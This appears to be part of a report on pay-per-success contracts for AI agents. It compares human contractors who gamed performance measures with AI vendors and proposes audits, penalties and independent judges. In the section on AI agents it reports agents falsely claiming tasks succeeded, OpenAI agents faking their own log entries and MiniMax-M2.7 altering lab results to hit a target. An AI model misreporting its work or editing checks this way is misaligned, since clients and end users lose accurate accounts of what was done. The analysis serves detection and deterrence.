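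The clinics may have been acting in their patients' interests. Carlo and colleagues note that another study of the same system found that clinics referred more patients elsewhere and matched them better with suitable treatment. A clinic that sends its most severe outpatients to a residential programme may be helping them, but its success rate rises whether or not the move helps them. Routing hard support cases to human staff is ambiguous for the same reason.

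Maine later changed the contract to combine a base payment with incentive payments and penalties, and the state assessed results every quarter. Two evaluations found no sign that clinics were selecting patients, but they found no change in how much treatment patients used or in the measures of how clinics delivered it. Gaming may be more common than reported, because researchers had checked for it or for patient selection in only eight of the 17 payment schemes that Carlo and colleagues reviewed.

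### Choosing when to count a trainee

A contractor can also raise its success rate without reporting anything false. From 1982, the US Job Training Partnership Act funded more than 620 local centres that trained people on low incomes. Centres that met their targets received modest budget increases. The most important target was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre formally closed their case.

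Under an earlier programme, centres could choose when to close a case, and some kept cases open for two or three years after their last contact with the person. The Department of Labor therefore told centres to close a case after 90 days without training. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) examined how centres used those 90 days.

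If a trainee had a job when the training ended, the centre usually closed the case at once, before the trainee could lose the job. Otherwise, it waited until the trainee found work, or until the last permitted day if they never did. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that the centres' employment rates would have been 20 percent lower on average if they had been required to record every trainee's employment status on the last day of training. A centre reporting 60%, for example, would have reported about 48%.

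Waiting can be reasonable, since people often need a few weeks to find a job. The centres' behaviour at the end of the financial year is harder to excuse. Suppose a centre needs a 64% employment rate to earn its reward. By June it has closed 300 cases, 210 of them with a job (70%), and it still has 25 unemployed people on its books. It can close all 25 cases, finish the year at 64.6% and start the next year without them. If only 195 of the 300 had jobs (65%), closing the 25 cases would lower the rate to 60%, so the centre does better to hold them until July. A centre far below the target will miss it anyway, so it loses nothing by closing them now. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the data, with centres closing unemployed trainees' cases sooner when they were doing either very well or very badly against the target.

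The gaming may have harmed trainees as well as distorting the reported results. The centres that gamed the most had the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. Courty and Marschke think staff spent time managing the caseload that they could have spent on training. Barnow and Smith, in a review of research on these programmes, describe the apparent harm as surprisingly large, but point out that the comparisons between centres were not experimental. A badly run centre might produce small gains and therefore have more unemployed trainees to hide.

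Centres could also choose whom to count. Some helped people look for work without enrolling them, then enrolled anyone who found a job and closed the case soon after. Interviews at 12 centres found that 53% of the people who had been offered a place but never enrolled had received some help. In 1992, the department required centres to count people as soon as they received any substantial service.

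The department had already begun in 1990 to replace the main target with measures of employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. When Courty and Marschke asked administrators how they responded, nine of the 11 who answered this part of the survey said that staff had started tracking people for those three months. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing during that time, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on. All the administrators said that contact stopped after the third month, though trainees who had needed childcare to keep a job probably still needed it.

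Barnow and Smith conclude that the short-term measures had little or no relationship to the programme's long-run effect on earnings or employment. Measuring that effect took a seven-year randomised experiment at 16 centres, which by one estimate cost more than $21 million. Running such a study every year to decide which centres deserved a bonus would have been impractical.

### A 99% success rate in England

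England's Troubled Families programme used a stronger incentive, a payment for each success. After the riots of August 2011, the government set out to "turn around" 120,000 families with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. It offered councils up to £4,000 per family. In the first year, it paid £3,200 of this when a council began work with a family and £800 when the council reported success. By the third year, the split was £1,600 and £2,400.

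A council could claim the second payment if the children were attending school and the family's antisocial behaviour and youth crime had fallen by set amounts. It could also claim if an adult had left benefits for sustained work. Councils based these claims on local records, and their own internal auditors checked them. By May 2015, councils had reported turning around 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 98.9%.

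In the official evaluation, completed in 2016, Day, Bryson and colleagues compared families in the programme with similar families outside it. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the programme had significantly affected employment, benefit claims, school attendance or offending, though families in the programme told interviewers that they felt more confident about the future and were managing better financially.

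The two results are compatible because payment depended on whether a family had improved, while the evaluation tested whether the programme had caused the improvement. Councils picked families when things were going badly, and some of those families would have recovered anyway. A teenager in trouble with the police at 15 may have calmed down by 16, with or without a caseworker. The council could claim its payment either way without falsifying anything.

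Many councils supplied patchy data for the first evaluation, and the researchers followed families for too short a time to see slow changes, so their failure to detect an effect doesn't prove that there was none. An evaluation of the programme's second phase, published in 2019, found that fewer children in the programme went into care than in a matched comparison group. But nothing in the first evaluation supports a success rate near 99%. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee said in its December 2016 report, *Troubled Families: Progress Review*, that the phrase "turned around" was misleading, since a family could meet the short-term criteria without any lasting change. It also criticised the government's delay in publishing the first evaluation.

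The nearest equivalent in customer service is an end user whose problem goes away by itself. If a late parcel arrives an hour after the shopper asks an agent about it, the shopper won't write again, and the vendor may record a resolution.

Some governments have gone back to fixed payments after trying performance contracts. Koning and Heinrich (2013) note that these contracts tend to raise measured performance but often distort behaviour.

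### Jet engines that earn money by flying

Pay for results has worked better in aviation. When an airline pays for engine repairs by time and materials, the manufacturer earns more if the engine breaks down more often. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays according to how much the engine flies, and the manufacturer covers the repairs. Rolls-Royce sells a well-known version called "Power by the Hour".

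In *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (2012), Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues used a major engine manufacturer's records to test whether performance-based contracts make aircraft engines more reliable. Under these contracts the manufacturer pays for repairs, which gives it a reason to maintain the engines better but gives the airline less reason to treat them gently. Airlines also choose their contracts, and one that expects trouble may be the keenest to have the manufacturer pay for repairs. The researchers therefore modelled the choice of contract first and then estimated its effect on reliability.

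In a study of one manufacturer, engines were 25–40% more reliable under performance-based contracts. An engine that would otherwise run for 10,000 hours between unplanned removals would run for 12,500 to 14,000. The data suggested that this was because scheduled maintenance was more frequent and the work at each visit was better. The estimate depends on the study's model of contract choice being right, but both sides could see how reliable the engines were.

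Flying hours are much harder to fake than a caseworker's report. The airline operates the aircraft and logs every flight, so the manufacturer being paid does not control the count. Pilots, airports and air traffic controllers also record each flight, so the manufacturer could not easily bill for one that never happened. Safety rules also require accurate hours, because the hours determine when parts need replacing.

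Flying hours are also close to what the airline wants, because it earns money from passengers when its planes fly. Closing a trainee's case, by contrast, does nothing for the trainee. The airline and the contractor can still dispute who caused a breakdown, but the contractor would find it hard to claim success while the engine is in the workshop.

### Charging for tags nobody wore

The Ministry of Justice hired G4S and Serco to fit electronic tags to offenders in England and Wales and monitor their curfews. It paid them for each day of monitoring, not for results. In July 2013, the Justice Secretary, Chris Grayling, told Parliament that the companies had charged for people who were back in prison, had left the country or had never worn a tag. In a few cases they had kept charging after the person had died.

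Part of the dispute was about when charges should stop. A company that bills until it receives formal notice that an order has ended can keep charging for months after removing the equipment. It may believe the contract allows this, and it has little reason to ask for the missing notice. Weisbrod, writing about public funding more generally, observes that gaming is only sometimes illegal.

Serco repaid £68.5 million and G4S repaid £108.9 million in settlements that mostly concerned tagging. Subsidiaries of both companies later accepted responsibility for fraud in agreements with prosecutors, but those cases were about hiding their true profits from the ministry. They did not establish that anyone had intended to bill for tags that didn't exist.

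The payer's failure to check mattered at least as much as the pricing model. Grayling said the ministry's contract managers had found some of the billing problems in 2008 and done nothing substantial about them. A day of monitoring seems easy to count, and the ministry could have checked the invoices against its own prison records. A client that buys AI by the token or the action is in a similar position if it never checks the bill against other records.

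### What carries over to AI agents

These cases support the prediction that contractors will manipulate the measure when it is easy to do so. The incentives in Maine and in the US training programme were fairly weak. Training centres gamed their employment rates to win a slightly larger budget, which their managers could not take home. An AI vendor keeps the money it earns, so its incentive could well be stronger.

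A client cannot use the size of the effect among caseworkers in the 1980s to estimate what share of an AI vendor's resolutions is false. The studies of software outsourcing are even less useful for this, since none of them counted false claims of completion.

Agents leave much better evidence than caseworkers do. Lu had to infer misreporting from statistics because nobody had recorded what happened to each patient. A log can show every message an agent sent and every tool it called. If the agent told a shopper it had issued a refund but the log contains no call to the payment system, a program can find the mismatch in seconds. Researchers in Maine had to compare two sets of records to run a similar check on 700 episodes of treatment.

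But the vendor usually holds the log, and OpenAI's agents have faked entries in their own logs. Even a perfect log may not show whether the task succeeded. It can show that an agent gave correct instructions for resetting a router, but not whether the router then worked. The client needs evidence of that from outside the conversation, such as a repeat call or a device that comes back online. This evidence would serve the same purpose as Lu's objective measure, provided the vendor cannot influence it.

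An agent also repeats the same behaviour across many clients. Each of the 620 training centres had its own staff, who had to work out how to use the 90-day rule. If an AI vendor changes one instruction, every client may get the new behaviour the same afternoon. Suppose 2,000 clients each have 500 recorded successes a month, and a change makes an extra 5% of them false. That comes to 50,000 false successes and, at $0.99 each, nearly $50,000 a month. Each client would pay only about $25 of that, so few would investigate.

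Repetition also makes testing easier. A client can run the failed-refund test on an agent 100 times, whereas a government cannot send the same unemployed person to a training centre that often. If 5% of recorded successes were false, a random check of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. A client that found one would have reason to warn the vendor's other clients, though their settings may differ. It would also need to repeat the test, since the vendor can change its agent at any time. The Department of Labor took years to notice each new trick and rewrite its rules, and an AI vendor may release several versions of its agent during a one-year contract.

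The most important difference is probably how much effort a false report takes. A training centre had to watch its caseload, keep in touch with former trainees and persuade employers to wait. This took staff time, which limited how much gaming was worth doing. An agent can give a false assurance with almost no effort, so no such limit applies.

In the training programme, trainees apparently lost out because staff spent time managing the figures. An agent's false assurance to a shopper takes less effort, but it harms the shopper by stopping them from asking again.

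People can also refuse to lie, or they can report those who do. A clinic that wants 50 clinicians to exaggerate their patients' progress needs most of them to cooperate, and any one of them might tell the state. A vendor needs only a few engineers to change an agent's instructions, and it may need nobody if the false reports come from a metric used in training. An agent has no career to protect, but Smyth and colleagues found false reports even with no payment at stake, and so did Advani. In Maine, a state official could ask why the reports had improved after the contract changed, but an agent's reports may have been wrong from the start, so there may be no such change to notice.

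The pressure to meet a contract's targets can still pass to whoever does the work. Barnow and Smith describe research on a training authority in Cook County, Illinois, which wrote targets into its subcontractors' contracts. These were often higher than its own, so that it would still meet its overall target if a few subcontractors failed. An AI vendor that has promised a client a 65% resolution rate might likewise tune its agent to record 70%.

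The jet-engine result should carry over best to tasks where the client already has its own record of the results. A retailer can see refunds leave its bank account, and a software company can see from its own monitoring whether a new service stays up. Advice, long document reviews and conversations in which the customer stops replying are more like addiction treatment and job training, because the best evidence of success comes later or from someone the vendor doesn't control.

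## Which contract terms make overstating unprofitable?

A contract can reduce the gain from falsely reporting success by making false reports easier to catch, making each one cost the vendor more, or lowering the fee for each success. All three approaches have drawbacks, and some make honest work less profitable.

### Evidence the vendor does not write

The simplest remedy is to pay only for results that appear in the client's systems, which makes overstatement more likely to be detected. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* describes a hypothetical vendor that charges $1.25 for each invoice its agents process without human help. The vendor earns the fee only if the invoice appears correctly in the client's accounting system, the approvals followed the client's rules, and nobody reversed the transaction for cause within an agreed period.

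Connecting billing to the client's systems may cost a small client more than it saves. A check against those systems fails if the agent can edit the record, as MiniMax-M2.7 did when it changed patients' laboratory results to meet a target. A bank statement is therefore better evidence of a refund than a status field the agent fills in. Much advice leaves no record in the client's systems, so the check can't cover it.

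For that kind of work, the client can ask the end user whether the task succeeded. In Advani's tests, false successes were rare in the one domain where the simulated customer could check the system. But many satisfied people never reply. If an agent solves 600 cases and 30% of those end users confirm it, the vendor needs $3.30 per confirmed case to earn what it would from $0.99 for each of the 600. At that higher price, the vendor gains over three times as much from a false assurance that the end user confirms, and it has more reason to pester people for confirmation. A client could instead contact a random sample of end users a week later, though few may answer.

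Paying later gives problems time to surface. Suppose 5% of shoppers with a missing refund complain within a day, and 40% within two weeks. In the earlier worked example, delaying payment from the first day to the fourteenth turns the vendor's average gain of $0.79 per false report into a loss of $0.29. At 10% annual interest, waiting a month for $0.99 costs the vendor less than a cent. The vendor may mind more about having a month's revenue tied up and about arguing over whether a returning shopper has the same problem. Delaying payment works only if complaints reach the billing record, including those from shoppers who phone instead of reopening the chat.

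### Refunds, random audits and penalties

A refund alone deters little, because the vendor still keeps the fee for every false report that nobody notices. If the vendor in the worked example lost only the refund and future business, false reports would be profitable until the client caught about 86% of them. Adding a penalty to the refund increases the vendor's loss each time it is caught, so the client can catch a smaller share of false reports and still make them unprofitable.

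Suppose a client checks a random share, a, of the resolutions on its bill, and the checks are always right. The fee is $0.99. On average, a false report earns the vendor 0.99 × (1 − a), because the vendor keeps the fee only if nobody audits the case. It also costs the vendor a × F, where F is the penalty on top of the refund. The gain disappears when

F = 0.99 × (1 − a) / a

The table adds the cost of the audits, assuming each takes three minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, or $1.50.

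| Share of resolutions audited | Penalty per false report found | Audit cost per resolution billed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $98.01 | $0.015 |
| 5% | $18.81 | $0.075 |
| 10% | $8.91 | $0.15 |
| 20% | $3.96 | $0.30 |
| 50% | $0.99 | $0.75 |

These penalties leave out future business and retries. Using the earlier example's values for both lowers the penalty at a 10% audit rate only slightly, to about $8.30.

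When a client audits 10% of billed resolutions, a penalty of nine times the fee has the same effect as applying the sample's error rate to the whole bill. If 500 of 10,000 billed resolutions are false, a client that audits 1,000 should find about 50. The vendor would refund $49.50 and pay $445.50 in penalties, a total of $495, which is what it charged for all 500. The contract could simply require the vendor to refund the same percentage of the bill as the auditors reject in the sample. This refund cannot exceed the bill, so a vendor may accept it more readily than a large fine.

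Small samples make the deduction unreliable. When 5% of resolutions are false, a client that audits 50 of 500 has about a 10% chance of finding at least five false ones, which would make the vendor refund at least twice what it should. The two sides could pool several months of audits before calculating the refund.

If the contract deducts exactly the error rate, a false report earns the vendor no more than an admitted failure, but the vendor still has no financial reason to pay engineers to prevent false reports. The contract should therefore deduct somewhat more. If auditors wrongly reject 2% of real successes, an honest vendor loses 2% of its revenue, so it will want a right of appeal or a higher price.

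### Who should pay the judge?

Audits deter false reports only if the auditor is honest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how an auditor's pay affects honesty. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the estimated cost of taking the pollution measurements properly, so some auditors probably did not take them.

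The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

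Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using more honest auditors. The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

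The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. A factory could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if no one repeated the measurements, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract business without random assignment.

Checks on a vendor's claims also need to carry consequences. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to one of its funders, describes a separate trial that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more factories for violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this was because a citation was still several steps away from any sanction. Similarly, a client that audits an AI vendor but has no right to cut the bill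 could catch more overstated successes without getting the vendor to overstate less.

With AI agents, the judge is often a language model that the vendor runs. Having the client run it instead would only reverse the conflict of interest. A closer equivalent of the Gujarat system would be a fund that both sides pay into. The fund would pay a fixed fee per case to a judge drawn at random from several independent companies, and people with access to the client's payment records would recheck a fifth of the verdicts. Changing judges would also make it harder for a vendor to train its agent to get favorable verdicts from a particular one.

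An independent judge can still be inaccurate. The language models in Advani's study were bad at spotting false successes even though no vendor was paying them, so a fair judge still needs evidence from outside the transcript. Gujarat also had a regulator that could revoke auditors' licences, and the researchers raised the money for the fund. Buyers of AI agents would have to write those powers and payments into their contracts. Honest judging would probably also cost them more, since the new audit fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what factories had been paying.

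### When checking costs more than the task

A $1.50 check costs more than the $0.99 resolution it examines, and reviewing a difficult software fix can take an engineer longer than writing one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* gives an example in which checking costs as much as the client would otherwise gain from the deal. A good model costs the vendor $1 to run and produces work worth $2 to the client, while a free model produces work worth nothing. The client can tell them apart only by paying $1 for an inspection. It also pays the vendor $1, so it gains nothing.

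In theory, random inspection can make this deal viable. The client could inspect one job in ten and pay the vendor $10 if the work is good, but nothing for jobs it doesn't inspect. The vendor still averages $1 per job, and the client keeps 90 cents. If the client inspects one job in 100 and pays $100, it keeps 99 cents. The paper proves that a client free to promise any payment can push its inspection costs towards zero in this way, but describes such contracts as impractical. The vendor would almost never receive any money, and the client could suddenly owe a very large sum. If an inspection could only reduce the payment, as is more usual, random checks would not help in this example.

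The paper proposes that the client look at a cheap signal first and pay for a closer inspection only when that signal makes it worthwhile. The researchers tested this on recorded answers from three older OpenAI models. The cheap signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the costly one was a comparison with a reference answer from GPT-4. Under the best contract, the client inspected only short answers, paying $0.47 for each one that beat the reference and $0.03 for each long answer. If a winning answer is worth $2, this left the client with an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract that did not adapt inspection to the signal.

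In a second experiment, on software repairs, the client ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the client did best to run the extra ones if the code had passed the first two. At a higher price, it did better to run them only if the code had failed both, and at a still higher price, not to run them at all. Expensive tests could therefore lead a client to stop checking apparent successes and so miss the false ones.

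The vendor in this model can secretly use a cheaper AI model but cannot fake the signals, whereas a real vendor could easily make answers longer or shorter. A client worried about false reports should use a first signal that the vendor cannot write, such as whether the end user came back, and also inspect some cases that look fine.

Sampling works for support calls because there are thousands of similar ones. It helps less when a client buys one security audit a year, though the client may still be able to check some things cheaply, such as whether the agent opened every file. If a useful check costs more than the agent saves, the client may be better off not delegating the task.

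### Clients who leave after the first success

Paying per success can discourage good work even when every recorded success is real. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a client that keeps requesting attempts at a task until one succeeds, then leaves. The vendor collects one fee whichever AI model it uses, so it earns most from the model with the lowest cost per success. It therefore prefers a cheaper, less reliable model whenever the cost is lower by a larger factor than the success rate.

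In a public test of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, though both models are now old. Opus succeeded 1.22 times as often but cost 3.36 times as much. If an attempt with Sonnet costs the vendor $1, a success costs it an average of $2 with Sonnet and $5.51 with Opus. Raising the fee does not make Opus more profitable than Sonnet, because the vendor receives the same fee for a success with either model. Sonnet also fails more often before it succeeds, and a vendor that reported one of those failures as a success would collect the fee at once and save the cost of further attempts.

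A bonus for a perfect record gives the vendor no reason to pay for a better model if the client leaves after the first failure. In that case, the record is never perfect when the contract ends, so the vendor cannot earn the bonus.

Velasevic and colleagues propose a single payment when the client leaves. The vendor receives it if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheaper one. If the promised model succeeds 61% of the time and the cheaper one 50%, about 56% or more of the attempts must have succeeded. They prove that this kind of contract needs the smallest maximum payment of any that keeps the vendor on the promised model, whatever rule the client uses to decide when to leave.

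That payment can still be large. A client that leaves at the first success would pay only if the first attempt worked, which happens 61% of the time with Opus and 50% with Sonnet. Opus raises the chance of payment by 11 percentage points but adds $3.51 to the vendor's average costs, so the payment must be at least $32 to cover the difference. On average, the client would pay about $19 for work that costs the vendor $5.51, and an honest vendor would receive nothing 39% of the time. A more lenient rule would pay honest vendors more often, but the payment would have to be even larger.

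The design also assumes that someone can measure the quality of each attempt correctly. It protects a client from a vendor that substitutes a cheaper model, but if the vendor supplies the record of successes, reporting false successes will help it qualify for payment.

### Lower fees per success

A client can also reduce the incentive to overstate by moving some of the payment from the fee per success into a fixed fee. In the worked example, a vendor facing a 20% detection rate gains $0.32 from a false report when a success pays $0.99, but loses about $0.08 when a success pays $0.25. The lower fee also reduces the share of false reports the client must catch to remove the gain, from 31% to about 17%. The fixed fee itself does not affect this calculation, so adding one without lowering the fee per success would not change the incentive.

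The drawback is that the vendor also earns less from real successes. In the earlier example, an improvement costing $0.10 was worth $0.19 to an honest vendor paid $0.99 per success. At $0.25 per success, it is worth about $0.08, so the vendor would not make it.

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, derive a rule for balancing payment for results against payment for inputs such as hours:

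weight on results / weight on inputs = noise in the cost measure / noise in the results measure

If the results measure has four times the variance (scatter due to chance) of the cost measure, it should carry a quarter as much weight. When the variance of either measure rises, the contract should also tie less of the total payment to these measures, because the vendor will charge extra for taking on more risk.

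Better tracking can make results easier to measure, but it may not show what caused them. If a subscriber talks to an agent in the same week as a price cut and then decides to stay, more data from the agent will not show which one was responsible. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect mixed fees to last wherever results are hard to attribute. Their rule deals with chance errors, which tend to average out over many cases. False reports, however, all push the count upwards, so a client cannot correct for them by collecting more of the same data.

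Some mixed contracts increase the incentive to overstate success. In another of Deloitte's examples, the monthly fee is $12,000 if the agent resolves 60–69% of eligible requests and nothing if it resolves fewer than 60%. A vendor with 595 successes out of 1,000 could collect $12,000 by falsely reporting five more, which is $2,400 for each false report. Job-training centres in the United States faced a similar threshold and timed their case closures around it. A fee that rises gradually with the success rate would avoid such jumps in payment.

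### Guarantees and audit rights

Some vendors already offer refunds. Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* promises new clients a refund of up to $1 million if they are dissatisfied within 90 days and have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations. The legal terms in Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) let the company reject requests made in bad faith and make fees non-refundable after the 90 days. Fini (2025) lets large new clients cancel and owe nothing for the first 90 days if its agent misses performance benchmarks.

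A refund for any dissatisfied client is a fairly strong deterrent, because a single discovered overstatement can cost the vendor three months of fees, and eligibility does not depend on the vendor's own count of successes. But the refund protects the client only for the first 90 days of the contract, and the vendor can change its agent after that.

Intercom also offers to pay certain large clients $1 million if Fin does not reach a 65% resolution rate. For a client with 250,000 conversations a month, going from 64% to 65% adds 2,500 resolutions, which brings in $2,475 in monthly fees and could save Intercom the $1 million payment. If Fin's own count determines whether it met the target, the guarantee gives Intercom a much stronger reason to overstate success than the fee does.

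The standard terms offer less protection. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) caps each side's liability at 12 months of fees, with some exceptions. It also treats information about the product's performance as confidential and bars clients from publishing it. The cap does not apply to a client that breaks this rule. A client that found false resolutions could therefore face unlimited liability for publishing its results, which makes overstating less likely to damage the vendor's reputation. Large clients may be able to negotiate different terms.

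In its *Additional Product Terms*, Intercom excludes any warranty on its AI products' output and warns clients not to rely on that output without checking its accuracy, including through human review. At $0.99 per resolution, few clients could afford to review every answer.

*Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, recommends borrowing terms from outsourcing contracts. In ordinary software contracts, the vendor may promise only that the system will be available, often 99.99% of the time, and show clients a general report on its controls. Under the recommended terms, the vendor would commit to performance targets, such as processing 99% of invoices correctly, and credit the client when it misses them. It would also keep readable logs of its agents' decisions and let clients audit them. A client would still need to specify who measures the 99%, and check that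 the credits outweigh the fees the vendor earns from errors nobody finds.

### Accounting rules and the law

How a contract defines success also affects when the vendor can record revenue. Deloitte explains that under US accounting rules, a vendor that provides continuous access to an agent can often record success fees as revenue when the successes occur, but only if the contract defines success clearly and objectively. Otherwise, the vendor may have to estimate the total fees in advance and spread them over the contract. Deloitte's examples of suitable criteria include validation by an agreed method and a period in which nobody reverses or challenges the result.

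This gives vendors a reason to write clear definitions, but a clear definition can still be lax. Twenty-four hours of silence, for example, is easy to measure but is weak evidence that the end user got a refund. Mixed fees are also less convenient to account for, because a vendor that also charges a fixed fee usually cannot use a shortcut that lets it record revenue as it invoices. Financial auditors may catch some false charges, but the company they audit normally chooses and pays them, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors.

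*Software's Fourth Pricing Revolution Emerging for AI Agents* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2025) predicts a wave of disputes over vague definitions of success, with vendors overstating performance and buyers underreporting value. Regulators have so far acted on advertising claims. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Workado to stop making unsupported claims about its tool for detecting AI-written text. The company had advertised 98% accuracy, but the commission said independent testing had found 53% on general-purpose text.

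The same principle could apply to an advertised resolution rate. It is harder to apply to an invoice, because a contract that counts silence as a resolution may allow the vendor to charge even when the agent solved nothing. A client with such a contract would have to show that the vendor misled it about what counted as a resolution.

US government clients have a stronger remedy. Under the False Claims Act, a vendor that knowingly bills the government for false successes can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the government caught a third of the false billing, the triple damages alone would cancel the vendor's gain. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a vendor could be liable if it had good reason to doubt its agent's reports of success and billed without checking them.
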